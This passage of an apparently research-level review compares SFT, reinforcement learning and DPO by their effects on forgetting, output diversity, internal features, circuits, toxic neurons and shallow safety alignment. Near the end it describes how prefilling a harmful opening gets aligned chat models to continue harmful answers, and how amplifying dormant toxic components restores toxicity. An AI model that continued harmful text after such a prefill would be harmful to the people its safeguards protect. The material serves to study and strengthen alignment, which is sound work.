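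Liang and colleagues proved that this can happen when the new task's prompts differ from the old ones and the teacher's bias toward particular wording is stronger for one kind of answer than for another. From the same starting point, reinforcement learning made no errors on either task. The proof for SFT applies only to a limited period of training and to a starting model with no bias toward particular wording.

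The protection also requires a reward that doesn't depend on style. Human raters and reward models often give higher scores to responses with a particular length or layout, so preference tuning could teach a style much as SFT does.

### Forgetting within reinforcement learning

On-policy training can also make a model forget what it learned earlier in the same run. In *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026) tracked success rates on individual problems during training. If a model's success rate on one problem rises from 20% to 80% and then falls to 50%, comparing only the start and end shows a 30-point gain and misses the 30-point drop from the peak.

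A problem stops influencing GRPO once all the sampled answers to it are right. Updates from other problems can then undo what the model learned. If the model no longer finds a correct answer even occasionally, reinforcement learning has no success to reward and can't restore the ability.

To isolate the effect of this changing data, Shen and colleagues saved the successful answers from GRPO runs and used them for SFT. They trained one model on the answers in their original order and another on the same answers shuffled. The table gives two of the six comparisons. "Solved in 64 tries" estimates how often at least one of 64 sampled answers would be correct.

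| Model and task | Order | Solved in one try | Solved in 64 tries | Loss from best level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B, mathematics | Original | 23.2% | 51.9% | 7.9 points |
| Qwen 2.5 3B, mathematics | Shuffled | 26.0% | 59.4% | 3.6 points |
| Llama 3.2 3B, programming | Original | 53.2% | 71.2% | 12.4 points |
| Llama 3.2 3B, programming | Shuffled | 57.0% | 77.6% | 4.3 points |

The original order caused more forgetting in all six comparisons, and in five of them the model solved fewer problems in 64 tries. Both models trained on the same answers with the same settings, so the order must explain the difference. Mixing earlier successes back into the ordered training reduced forgetting in every case. Doing this during reinforcement learning also reduced forgetting and helped the models keep a wider range of solutions.

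This doesn't contradict *Retaining by Doing*, which measured losses on tasks outside the training data. A model can keep those abilities and still lose the ability to solve some of the problems it was trained on. RLHF may cause less of this loss, since a reward model's varied scores keep mastered problems in training. Shen and colleagues' experiments don't test this because they used only tasks with checkable answers.

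### What averages hide

A model can keep its average score and still lose variety in its answers. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) compared RLHF and SFT models trained to summarise text and follow instructions. The RLHF models handled unfamiliar prompts better. But when each model answered the same prompt several times, the RLHF models' answers were much more alike in wording and meaning.

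The RLHF objective can produce this narrowing even when two answers are almost equally good. Suppose the reference model is equally likely to write either of two stories, and the reward model scores them 1.0 and 1.2, a difference few readers would notice. With β = 0.1, the optimal model multiplies the odds of the second story by $e^{0.2/0.1} \approx 7.4$, so it writes that story 88% of the time instead of 50%.

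A model can give less varied answers without solving fewer problems. Ettinger and colleagues found that DPO lowered the entropy of Olmo 3's 7B Think model, concentrating its probability on fewer continuations. Yet on competition mathematics, the DPO model was more likely than the SFT model to find a correct answer within a given number of tries, up to the 32 they tested. DPO seems to have removed more bad attempts than good ones.

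Each of those mathematics problems has one correct answer, so the test can't show whether the model's stories or advice became more alike. Standard chat tests can easily miss that loss of variety too. AlpacaEval judges one answer per prompt, so a model could score well on it while giving almost the same story to everyone who asks for one.

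## Which features and circuits change

Two models can give the same answers through different internal computations, so scores and sampled text can't show how much training changed those computations. In most comparisons of model internals, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) changes more than reinforcement learning on checkable tasks does. There is less evidence on preference tuning, but the most evenly matched comparison found that SFT and direct preference optimization (DPO) preserved the most important parts of one circuit equally well.

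### Looking inside two models

Each layer of a language model produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token it processes. A sparse autoencoder is a smaller network that learns to rebuild these activations by combining only a few directions at a time from a large dictionary. Each direction is a candidate feature. Researchers find out what a feature represents by looking at the text on which it is most active, such as apologies or the edges of formulas.

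Separately trained autoencoders number their features arbitrarily, so feature 4974 in one has no connection with feature 4974 in another. Crosscoders, which researchers at Anthropic introduced in 2024, avoid this problem by learning one dictionary for both models. For a text $x$, a crosscoder computes a single strength $f_j(x)$ for each feature $j$, then rebuilds each model's activations $h$ using that model's own direction $d_j$:

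$$h^{\text{base}}(x) \approx \sum_j f_j(x)\, d_j^{\text{base}}, \qquad h^{\text{tuned}}(x) \approx \sum_j f_j(x)\, d_j^{\text{tuned}}$$

(Both sums also include a constant term.) If a feature matters in only one model, its direction in the other should shrink to nothing. The usual measure of ownership is therefore the tuned model's share of the total length:

$$s_j = \frac{\lVert d_j^{\text{tuned}}\rVert}{\lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert + \lVert d_j^{\text{tuned}}\rVert}$$

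A score of 0 means that only the base model has the feature, 0.5 means that the models share it equally, and 1 means that only the tuned model has it. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) uses a slightly different formula. A feature with length 1 in the base model and 3 in the tuned model scores 0.75 here but 0.83 there, so cut-offs based on different formulas are not interchangeable.

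In a circuit search, researchers test the model's own parts, often attention heads, which bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. They can switch off a head, or replace its output with the output it gave on a different prompt, and see whether the model's answer changes. The heads with the largest effects form at least part of the circuit for the behaviour being studied.

### How crosscoders can mislead

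The original crosscoder penalizes the length of every direction to keep the dictionary sparse. Minder and colleagues showed that this penalty can make a feature shared by both models look as if tuning created it. In one form of this error, called complete shrinkage, the base model has the feature weakly, and the penalty shrinks the base model's direction for it to zero.

Suppose a feature's true length is 1 in the tuned model and 0.2 in the base model, and that the crosscoder minimises the squared error plus 0.4 per unit of length. The best lengths are then 0.8 in the tuned model and 0 in the base model. The feature's score, which is the tuned model's share of the combined length, comes out as 1, as if training had created the feature, although the true score is 0.83.

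The other form, latent decoupling, happens when the crosscoder uses different features to reconstruct the same information in the two models. For example, it might use one feature for "refusing a medical question" in the tuned model, and a combination of "refusing" and "medicine" in the base model. The single feature would look new even though both models represent the idea.

To detect these errors, Minder and colleagues calculated what multiple of each supposedly new direction best fit the base model's activations, and compared it with the multiple that best fit the tuned model's. They applied this test to the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. The original crosscoder had labelled 3,176 features as chat-only, and most showed signs of shrinkage or decoupling. A crosscoder that keeps only the most active features, without penalizing vector length, largely avoided both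 errors. The chat-only features it found included ones for false information, personal questions and several kinds of refusal.

Crosscoders can also miss real changes. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Delta-Crosscoder* that only a limited number of features can be active at once, and that common shared features do the most to reduce reconstruction error. A rare feature that training has changed may therefore be missing from the dictionary, even if it controls an important behaviour.

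One version of the crosscoder adds a training term that rewards it for predicting the difference between the two models' activations. Researchers tested it on ten models fine-tuned for narrow behaviours, such as treating a false claim as true or hiding a secret word. They found features that strengthened or weakened the trained behaviour when added or subtracted, while existing crosscoders found none with comparable effects. A finding that most features are shared is therefore partly a product of the method, and it doesn't rule out a small change with large consequences.

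### SFT and reinforcement learning from one base

In *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) used crosscoders to compare SFT with reinforcement learning on mathematics. They started from two Qwen base models, with 4 and 7 billion weights, and trained one copy of each model with each method on the same dataset. The SFT copies imitated a teacher's full solutions, while the reinforcement learning copies learned from checkable rewards.

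Most features scored close to 0.5 after either kind of training, so the trained models shared them with the base. The methods differed in the rare features with extreme scores. SFT produced a substantial number above 0.8, including some close to 1. It also produced some close to 0, which suggests that it had dropped features of the base model. Reinforcement learning produced very few at either extreme. A crosscoder trained on all three models showed the same pattern, as did an experiment with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

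The reinforcement learning models changed less even though they had learned at least as much. The 7-billion-weight model scored 71.4% on a mathematics test after reinforcement learning and 69.2% after SFT. On a test of common sense, it scored 77.6% before training, 76.1% after reinforcement learning and 30.1% after SFT.

However, Shi and colleagues used the length penalty that causes shrinkage, so some of the apparently new SFT features may be old ones whose strength changed a lot. This would still be a larger change than reinforcement learning made, but of a different kind. The experiment also can't separate the effect of the loss from the effect of the source of the answers.

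Shi and colleagues also trained a separate crosscoder for each of five checkpoints in each run and listed the 50 features most specific to the trained model. Many features stayed on the list from one checkpoint to the next in SFT, but hardly any did in reinforcement learning until near the end. They concluded that reinforcement learning keeps reorganising the model's features. However, few features stood out in the reinforcement learning models, so small fluctuations could have changed which ones made the top 50. Shi and colleagues also warn that features from separately trained crosscoders are not directly comparable.

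*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Tang and colleagues, 2026) avoided the matching problem by training one sparse autoencoder on activations from the starting model and all its later checkpoints. The dictionary was then kept fixed, so each feature had the same meaning throughout the run. The study followed a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights through 13 checkpoints of GRPO on mathematics problems and measured how much each feature's average activity changed.

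Most of the change was in about ten features. The largest change in any feature was 0.013 at layer 6 and 0.060 at layer 27, near the model's output. The features that became more active mostly marked arithmetic signs, the edges of formulas and the start of new steps. Those that became less active were more often about the objects and units in the problem. About 86% of the total increase happened in the first 50 steps, which is evidence against constant reorganisation.

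These small changes visibly affected scores. The table compares the starting model, the same model with the strengthened features added artificially, and the model after reinforcement learning.

| | Starting model | With features added | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer in the required format | 5.0% | 19.2% | 17.5% |
| Required format used | 9.2% | 60.0% | 53.3% |

When Du and colleagues counted correct answers regardless of format, the added features made much less difference. Early training had mainly taught the model to present answers so that the checking program could find them. Another 2,000 steps raised accuracy by this measure from 30.0% to 40.8%, so longer training also improved the model's mathematics. The study had no SFT model for comparison. SFT on correctly formatted solutions might strengthen the same features with as little change elsewhere.

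### Which attention heads stay in use

*Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues, 2026) compared circuits in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct before and after training on science questions. Its reinforcement learning method was a variant of GRPO with right-or-wrong rewards and no KL penalty.

To find each circuit, the researchers used pairs of chemistry prompts that differed in one respect, such as the molecule in question. They learned a mask that selected attention heads and replaced their outputs on the first prompt with their outputs on the second. The training objective rewarded producing the second prompt's answer and penalized every head selected, so the heads left in the mask were the ones that carried the relevant information.

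The starting model's circuit contained 297 heads, about 52% of the total. After two passes over the data, the reinforcement learning model still used 72.5% of those heads and the SFT model 59.0%. The two methods were similar when success on the science questions was low, but they diverged as it rose. The reinforcement learning model also kept more of its older abilities, although its outputs had moved further from the starting model's in KL divergence. Shenfeld and colleagues had found that KL predicts forgetting, but they measured KL on the new task, whereas this study measured it on tests of older abilities.

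Circuits this large overlap a lot by chance. The SFT model's circuit contained 46% of all heads and the reinforcement learning model's contained 51%, so the overlap was only about 13 percentage points above chance for SFT and about 21 for reinforcement learning. The paper also gives lower overall overlaps of 52% for SFT and 68% for reinforcement learning, which would put SFT only 6 points above chance. Running the search twice on the unchanged starting model would show how much of the apparent loss is noise.

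The result is even harder to interpret because the order of training is unclear. According to the paper's method description, the reinforcement learning run started from the SFT model, but the paper's chart shows both runs starting with 100% of the original circuit. If the description is right, reinforcement learning must have restored heads that SFT had stopped using, and the experiment compares SFT alone with SFT followed by reinforcement learning. The experiment also covers only attention heads in one model, so it can't show what happened in the feed-forward layers, which contain most of a typical model's weights.

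### What happens between the base model and DPO

None of those three studies included a preference-tuned model. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, followed a circuit through the training stages of Tülu 3 and OLMo 2, which both include DPO. They studied prompts that hint at a wrong answer, such as "I think the answer is B". These hints often make models switch to B when they would otherwise answer correctly.

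A few attention heads were responsible for much of this. Gupta and colleagues reset the outputs of eight heads to their values without the hint. In three models with 7 to 9 billion weights, this reversed 69–92% of the switches. Resetting eight random heads reversed at most 8%.

These heads already existed in the base models. When Gupta and colleagues copied the base model's query and output weights for the heads into a fully trained model, it followed hints about as often as before. Later training therefore did not produce the behaviour by changing those weights, though it could have changed the heads' inputs.

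SFT could activate the circuit with very little data. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B rarely answered correctly in a chat format, so it had few correct answers to abandon. After SFT on about 200 ordinary assistant examples, none of which contained hints, it gave in to hints at least as often as the Tülu 3 SFT model, which had trained on 939,000 examples. This counts against the simple view that SFT builds new mechanisms while preference tuning only adjusts existing ones.

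The study's clearest comparison is between DPO and the reinforcement learning with checkable rewards that followed it. Hints had a stronger effect after the reinforcement learning in 12 of 13 tests. In Tülu 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B, giving one checkpoint the other's attention patterns in six middle layers moved the effect of a suggested answer 61–73% of the way to the other checkpoint's level. This late stage, which used a very small learning rate, thus changed how strongly the model used an existing circuit. But the comparison can't show whether DPO changed the circuit more or less than SFT did.

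In *Patches of Nonlinearity*, Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues (2026) compared the base, SFT and DPO versions of OLMo 2 to find where a model stores an instruction such as "Given an adjective, state its antonym." They saved the model's activations at the instruction's final punctuation mark, then ran the model on the adjective alone and inserted the saved activations at one or more layers. If the antonym rose in the model's ranking of next words, those layers had carried the instruction.

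The SFT and DPO models tended to store instructions in similar groups of layers, which differed from the base model's. For the antonym task in the 1-billion-weight models, the most effective combinations of layers mostly involved layers 14 or 15 in the SFT and DPO models, and layers 0 and 1 in the base model. All three models kept different instructions distinct enough that a simple classifier could identify the task from their activations with more than 98% accuracy.

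On this evidence, the main reorganisation happened during SFT, and DPO left it largely in place. But DPO started from the SFT model, as is typical, so the two methods weren't compared from the same starting point. DPO applied directly to the base model might have moved the instructions to the same layers.

### Whether DPO changes circuits less than online reinforcement learning

Zhang, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry*, reported strong internal changes after online (on-policy) reinforcement learning, and weak or inconsistent ones after DPO. They examined the connections through which one component's output reaches a later component. Removing each connection in turn would take too long, so they estimated the effect of its removal on the loss from a gradient:

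$$\text{importance} \approx -\,\langle \nabla_H \mathcal{L},\, O\rangle$$

Here $O$ is the earlier component's output, $H$ is the later component's input, and $\nabla_H\mathcal{L}$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to that input. The loss was higher when a model assigned a lower probability to its own solution to a mathematics problem. The comparison included only problems that both models in a pair had solved.

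The table gives the change in average importance (called activation intensity in the paper) from each SFT model to the model trained from it. The ranges cover different cut-off points in the solutions, except the shortest one for Mistral, where the values were close to zero.

| Starting SFT model | Further training | MATH problems | College mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Math 7B | GRPO | +4% to +19% | −6% to +2% |
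| Mistral 7B | PPO | +10% to +14% | +8% to +16% |
| Distilled Qwen | GRPO | +11% to +24% | +6% to +12% |
| Qwen2.5 | DPO | −4% to +2% | −5% to 0% |

DPO produced the smallest changes on the MATH problems. On college mathematics, though, the GRPO version of DeepSeek-Math changed no more than the DPO model. There was only one DPO pair, and it was built on a different model and data from the others, so something other than the method could also explain the contrast.

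The measure is also an average, so it can stay the same even if the connections that matter change completely. If one connection's importance falls from 3 to 1 and another's rises from 1 to 3, the average is still 2. A steady average after DPO doesn't show that DPO left the circuit unchanged. Zhang, Hao and colleagues also compared every model with its SFT predecessor, so their results don't include an estimate of how much SFT itself had changed the model.

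### SFT and DPO from the same checkpoint

Gupta and Gupta (2026), in *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery*, came closest to comparing the circuits of SFT and DPO models on equal terms. They studied how models respond when a passage in the prompt contradicts a fact they remember. They trained separate models from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO, SFT and DPO.

For each trained model audited, switching off all 336 attention heads one at a time identified the eight that most affected whether the model answered from the passage or from memory. The table gives the share of clear choices in which the model followed the passage, and how many of the starting model's top eight heads were still in the trained model's top eight.

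| Training | Followed the passage | Top heads kept |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.8% | – |
| GRPO, rewarded for correct answers | 56.9% | 8 of 8 |
| SFT without contradictions | 58.3% | 7 of 8 |
| SFT mostly on contradictions | 62.0% | 7 of 8 |
| DPO on contradictions | 64.6% | 7 of 8 |

DPO changed the behaviour most, raising the share from 58.6% to 96.4% on questions like those in its training data, yet it kept as many of the top heads as SFT did. In a model with 3 billion weights, SFT, DPO and GRPO each kept all eight. A search for the heads behind ordinary recall of facts found none of these eight, so the overlap was not an artifact of the search method.

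Rojas Nunez and colleagues found a lower overlap, 59%, for SFT, possibly in part because their circuit included half of all the heads. Many of those heads probably mattered only slightly and could easily drop out of a second search, whereas the top eight are likely to be more stable. The two studies also used different tasks and training data.

Gupta and Gupta then tested whether the trained models still relied on the same internal signal. They computed a direction from the starting model by taking its average activations when it followed the passage and subtracting its average activations when it followed memory. Subtracting this direction from the DPO model's activations cut the rate at which it followed the passage to 42.5%, compared with 70.1% for a random direction of the same length. For the SFT model trained mostly on contradictions, the rates were 26.7% and 67.2%.

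Both methods therefore strengthened something that the starting model already used. Earlier work on DPO and toxic language also found that DPO left existing abilities in place. But reuse can't fully explain DPO's gain, because adding the direction to the starting model reproduced only 35% of that gain at the highest strength that passed the checks for side effects.

The comparison is still unequal, because SFT made two passes over 1,500 examples while DPO made three passes over 4,500 preference pairs from a different dataset. DPO's longer training may help explain why it changed the behaviour more. It also makes DPO's preservation of the top heads slightly more impressive, though SFT preserved them equally well.

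A list of eight heads is also a coarse measure, because SFT or DPO could have changed many features elsewhere without altering the list. Researchers could look for such changes by training a crosscoder jointly on the starting, SFT and DPO models, similar to the three-model version that Shi and colleagues used for reinforcement learning.

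## What DPO does to toxic language inside a model

The idea that DPO leaves a model's old abilities in place comes largely from a case study of toxic language, such as insults and obscenities. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) used DPO to make GPT-2 Medium less toxic, then looked at what had changed inside it. They concluded that the model's toxic abilities were "not removed, but rather bypassed", meaning that the components that produce toxic language still worked but no longer activated.

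Later studies agree that the toxic components remain after DPO, but differ on how much their inactivity contributes to the drop in toxicity. It is unclear whether supervised fine-tuning (SFT) would also have left them in place.

### Finding the toxic components

GPT-2 Medium has 24 layers, each with a feed-forward block of 4,096 neurons. A block reads the current hidden state $x$ and adds this to it:

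$$\sum_i m_i\,v_i, \qquad m_i = \mathrm{GELU}(k_i \cdot x)$$

Each neuron has a key vector $k_i$, which determines when it activates, and a value vector $v_i$, which is what it adds. The GELU function leaves large positive inputs almost unchanged and turns negative inputs into small negative numbers.

Comparing a neuron's value vector with the output layer's token vectors shows which words the neuron promotes. One neuron in layer 12, for example, promoted "delusional", "hypocritical" and "arrogant".

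To find such neurons systematically, Lee and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's activations. It learned from 561,808 online comments, each labelled as toxic or not, and classified 94% of held-out comments correctly. The probe amounts to a single direction in the last layer's activations, and they selected the 128 value vectors closest to it in direction.

They then checked that these directions affect what the model writes. On 1,199 prompts chosen to draw out very toxic text, GPT-2's average toxicity score was 0.453 on a scale from 0 to 1. Subtracting the probe's direction from the last layer lowered the score to 0.245, and subtracting one neuron's value vector instead lowered it to 0.305.

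### How DPO kept them quiet

Lee and colleagues built the preference pairs by prompting GPT-2 with sentences from Wikipedia. The preferred text was GPT-2's own continuation, generated by choosing the most likely token at each step. To get the rejected text, they used the probe to push the model's activations towards toxicity. They made 24,576 pairs, but training stopped improving after about 6,700.

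DPO lowered the toxicity score to 0.208 but barely changed the weights. Lee and colleagues compared the weights before and after training by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The similarity was above 0.99 throughout the model, including for the toxic neurons.

A cosine similarity of 0.99 is weaker evidence of a small change than it sounds, because a vector can shift sideways by 14% of its length and still reach it. In Shiromani's controlled runs, SFT moved the weights by at most 3.7% of their length, so SFT would probably have reached 0.99 too. Lee and colleagues also report an average difference in length below 0.00001 for nearly all the weights, but they give no SFT figure for comparison.

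After DPO, the toxic neurons activated less strongly. Small changes in earlier layers added up to a shift in the hidden state, which Lee and colleagues call an offset. This offset moved the hidden state out of the regions where the toxic neurons activate. For example, if $k_i \cdot x$ falls from 1 to −1, the neuron's activation drops from 0.84 to −0.16, even though its own weights are the same.

Most value vectors in the layers just before a toxic neuron had moved in the opposite direction to the offset. They could still help produce the offset because most neurons are inactive on any given text, and in GPT-2 an inactive neuron has a slightly negative activation. Suppose an inactive neuron has an activation of −0.1, and DPO moves its value vector by −0.02 along the offset's direction. The neuron's contribution in that direction then changes by −0.1 × −0.02 = +0.002. A thousand such neurons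 would add 2, enough to switch off the toxic neuron in the example above.

Lee and colleagues restored the old behaviour without retraining by strengthening a handful of toxic components, which brought GPT-2's toxicity score back to 0.458, slightly above its level before DPO. The components therefore still work after DPO. But the intervention may not have undone what DPO did, since strengthening toxic components might make any model more toxic, including the original GPT-2. Applying the same intervention to the original model would have distinguished the two explanations.

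The first version of the study, from January 2024, covered only GPT-2. The conference version added Llama 2 7B, in which DPO lowered toxicity from 0.359 to 0.138. As in GPT-2, the toxic neurons kept their weights but became less active. However, Lee and colleagues did not find the same pattern of shifts in earlier layers. Llama's neurons have a gate, a second factor that multiplies their activation, and both factors fell. Two interventions to restore toxicity worked only partly, raising it to 0.217 and 0.244. The offset has therefore been shown in detail only in GPT-2, but the toxic neurons survived DPO in both models.

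### How much the toxic neurons matter

Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2025) present the main challenge to this account in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* They applied DPO to four models, using Lee and colleagues' preference data. For each model, they found the 256 neurons most aligned with a toxicity probe. Then, in the original model, they set only those neurons to the average activations they had after DPO. If silencing toxic neurons explains the effect, this should have lowered toxicity nearly as much as DPO did.

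It didn't. The last two columns of this table give the share of DPO's toxicity reduction that each intervention reproduced. Yang and colleagues used a different scoring tool, so their scores can't be compared with those above.

| Model | Toxicity before → after DPO | 256 toxic neurons | Every neuron that shifted away from toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.545 → 0.210 | 23.9% | 121% |
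| Mistral 7B | 0.507 → 0.191 | 16.5% | 117% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.496 → 0.241 | 3.1% | 85% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.488 → 0.245 | 2.5% | 94% |

An earlier version of the work, *Ablation is Not Enough to Emulate DPO*, put the toxic neurons' share at 31.8%. It estimated this from how much less the neurons added along the probe's direction, not from the text the model generated.

Yang and colleagues attribute the rest to small shifts across much of the network. After DPO, 52–58% of feed-forward neurons contributed less to the toxic direction than before, and the others contributed more. The neurons that contributed less fall into four groups, depending on whether their value vectors point towards or away from toxicity and whether their activations were positive or negative before DPO. Among them, those that point towards toxicity became less active, and those that point away from it became more active.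 Lee and colleagues had examined only neurons that point towards toxicity and had positive activations.

The last column of the table is weaker evidence than it looks, because Yang and colleagues chose those neurons by the direction they had moved. Even if DPO had shifted every neuron at random, about half would have moved away from toxicity, and copying only those shifts would probably have made the model less toxic. The figures can exceed 100% because the intervention leaves out the neurons that moved toward toxicity.

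A further experiment avoids part of this problem because it doesn't use the model after DPO. Yang and colleagues ranked neurons by how closely they aligned with the probe, then changed the activations of the top 55% by 1% each, in whichever direction should reduce toxicity. This reduced toxicity as much as DPO did on Llama and more than DPO did on the other three models, though the models' continuations of Wikipedia sentences overlapped less with the real text. The result makes it plausible that DPO also works through small shifts in many neurons.

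Both accounts hold that DPO spreads small changes over many neurons, but they differ on how those changes reduce toxicity. Lee and colleagues thought the changes worked by silencing a few toxic neurons, while Yang and colleagues think they mostly reduce toxicity directly. Lee and colleagues' test, which subtracted a single value vector from the last layer, reproduced 60% of DPO's effect. It could not have settled the disagreement, because subtracting a vector there can have a far larger effect than silencing the neuron that normally adds it.

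### Estimates from other studies

In *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) appear to find a much more concentrated effect. They trained three models of about 7 billion weights each, first with SFT on chat data and then with DPO on harmlessness preferences. They ranked neurons by how much their activations differed between the SFT and DPO models. Then they ran the SFT model, replacing the activations of the top 20,000 neurons (3–6% of the total) with the DPO model's at every token.

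By the paper's safety scores, this reproduced 81–102% of DPO's improvement on one benchmark and 71–82% on a harder one. Random sets of the same size had no effect. But 20,000 neurons is nearly 80 times as many as Yang and colleagues' 256, and the words these neurons promote have no obvious connection with safety. The results are compatible if DPO acts through thousands of neurons that don't look toxic. The training method could only rescale activations, so the results can't show whether DPO would have changed the neurons' weights.

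In *D-STEER*, Raina, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) describe DPO's effect in Llama 2 7B as a push in one direction. They trained the model on general chat preferences and measured how its final hidden state had shifted on new prompts. The shifts were almost parallel. Subtracting the average shift from the DPO model made it behave nearly like the original, and smaller subtractions had smaller effects. This is consistent with Yang and colleagues' findings, since small changes in many neurons can add up to a push in one direction.

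Raina and colleagues also argue from the DPO loss, which pushes the final hidden state in a fixed direction for any one pair of tokens. But *MetaSteer* (2026) points out that this direction changes with the pair, so the argument alone doesn't imply a common direction across examples. The measured shifts are better evidence of a common direction. They don't support Raina and colleagues' larger claim that DPO teaches models "to behave, not to believe", because the experiments did not measure belief separately from behaviour.

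A single direction can also reproduce an effect of SFT. Gupta and colleagues studied prompts that hint at a wrong answer. They took the average difference between an SFT model's activations and its base model's at one layer, then added it to the base model. The base model then followed the hints on 87% of test items, compared with 78% for the SFT model. So the pattern that Raina and colleagues found may not be specific to preference tuning.

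### Whether SFT would leave the same components

Lee and colleagues suspected that DPO's KL constraint kept its changes small and spread out. Ordinary fine-tuning has no such constraint, and an earlier study found that it made localised changes in late layers. Lee and colleagues didn't run SFT to test their explanation. The constraint may not be the reason, since GRPO's updates were about as sparse without a KL penalty as with one. Yang and colleagues expect to find similar groups of neurons in models trained with SFT, but left testing this to future work.

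No one seems to have published an experiment that trains one model with SFT on the preferred texts and another with DPO on the pairs, then compares their toxic neurons. Lee and colleagues' data would be a poor choice because their preferred texts were what GPT-2 was already most likely to write after a Wikipedia sentence. SFT on those texts would do little to make the model less toxic, so the toxic neurons would survive simply because the training had hardly changed the model's behaviour.

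Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, used both methods on Gemma 3 1B, but for opposite purposes. They used DPO to train the model to prefer its less toxic replies, which cut the share of toxic replies from 23% to 11%, and SFT to train it to imitate toxic comments, which raised the share from 22% to 38%. They then trained new probes to detect toxic replies from the model's activations. The probes ranked a toxic reply above a harmless one 77% of the time after DPO and 96% after SFT (chance is 50%). Toxicity was harder for the probes to detect after DPO than after SFT, which may mean that DPO changed how the model represents it. But the SFT model wrote far more toxic text, and each result comes from a single run.

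The closest matched comparison of SFT and DPO concerns refusals. In *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024) trained a small model on artificial strings that combined an operation with something to apply it to. They treated certain combinations as unsafe, much as "design" is harmless with "bicycle" but not with "bomb". They then used SFT to teach one copy of the model to answer unsafe strings with a refusal token, and DPO to teach another to prefer that token.

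DPO and SFT both made small changes to the late feed-forward layers, which acted mainly on unsafe strings and wrote to directions that the original weights hardly used. These changes redirected the processing of unsafe strings but left the original computation mostly intact. DPO separated safe from unsafe strings more clearly than SFT did. Extending the SFT update further made that model harder to trick, which suggests that SFT had made a similar but weaker change. In their checks on Llama models, Jain and colleagues compared only base models with finished chat models, so those results can't separate the effects of the two methods.

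This result and the hint-following study both suggest that SFT would leave the toxic neurons largely in place, at least at a modest learning rate. To test this, researchers could sample several continuations of toxic prompts from one model, using the least toxic as preferred texts and the most toxic as rejected ones. They would run SFT on the preferred texts and DPO on the pairs, each at several learning rates, then compare models that were equally non-toxic and predicted ordinary text equally well. For each model, they would measure how much the toxic neurons' weights had changed, how much of the drop in toxicity came from silencing those neurons, and how easily the toxic behaviour returned.

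The experiment would also need a model that had really lost the ability, to check that these measures can detect removal, and such a model may be difficult to produce. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) reports that a method for erasing knowledge worked poorly when adapted to toxicity, which is spread across many layers and required an objective that covers several layers at once.

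## What shallow and deep alignment mean, and how each is tested

DPO left GPT-2's toxic components intact but inactive, which many researchers would call "shallow" alignment. The term refers to at least four different problems, and a model can have one without the others. "Deep" alignment means the absence of whichever problem the writer has in mind.

| Alignment is shallow in | if the training | Usual test |
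|---|---|---|
| Position | mainly alters the first few tokens of an answer | Compare the model with its base token by token |
| Content | teaches style and format, not knowledge or values | See how much of the change simple restyling can reproduce |
| Persistence | wears off after a little further training | Train the model further and measure again |
| Reach | works only in situations like those in its data | Try unfamiliar prompts |

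For example, a model that can stop a dangerous answer at any point has alignment that is deep in position. If brief training on cooking questions removes that ability, its alignment is still shallow in persistence.

### Position: the first few tokens

The best-known evidence on position comes from Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. They took a fixed text $y$ and compared a chat model with its base model at each token $k$:

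$$D_k = \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{aligned}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k})\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k})\big)$$

Both models receive the same prompt and the same first $k-1$ tokens, so $D_k$ measures only how differently they predict the next token. Averaging $D_k$ over many texts shows where in an answer training changed the model's predictions.

The texts were harmful answers to 330 harmful requests. For both Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later. Once a harmful answer was under way, the chat models predicted its next words much as the base models did. They almost never wrote harmful answers on their own, but when given enough of the start of one, they continued it more than half the time.

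Refusals depended just as heavily on their opening words. Llama 2's chat model began 96.1% of its answers to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". When Qi and colleagues started the base model's answers with "I apologize, but I cannot", its share of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1%. The base model could already continue a refusal, so safety training only had to teach it to start one.

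They suggest that supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and RLHF both permit this shortcut. People who write example answers rarely start helping with a harmful request and then refuse, so SFT gives a model little practice in refusing partway through an answer. In RLHF the model writes the answers, and once it reliably opens with a refusal, harmful openings become too rare for the reward model to penalise. But the experiment used finished chat models, so it can't show how much each training stage contributed.

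Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025) isolated the preference stage in *Shallow Preference Signals* by comparing a DPO version of Llama 3 8B with its own SFT checkpoint on 1,000 ordinary instructions. The divergence was again high in the early tokens and fell later. They also ran DPO on shortened answers, starting from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Its length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 21.5% before training, 24.9% after DPO on full answers and 25.2% after DPO on the first half of each answer. So the first half contained most of what DPO could learn from the pairs. But half an answer is far more than a few tokens, and DPO on the first quarter brought no gain (21.1%).

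### Why the changes come early

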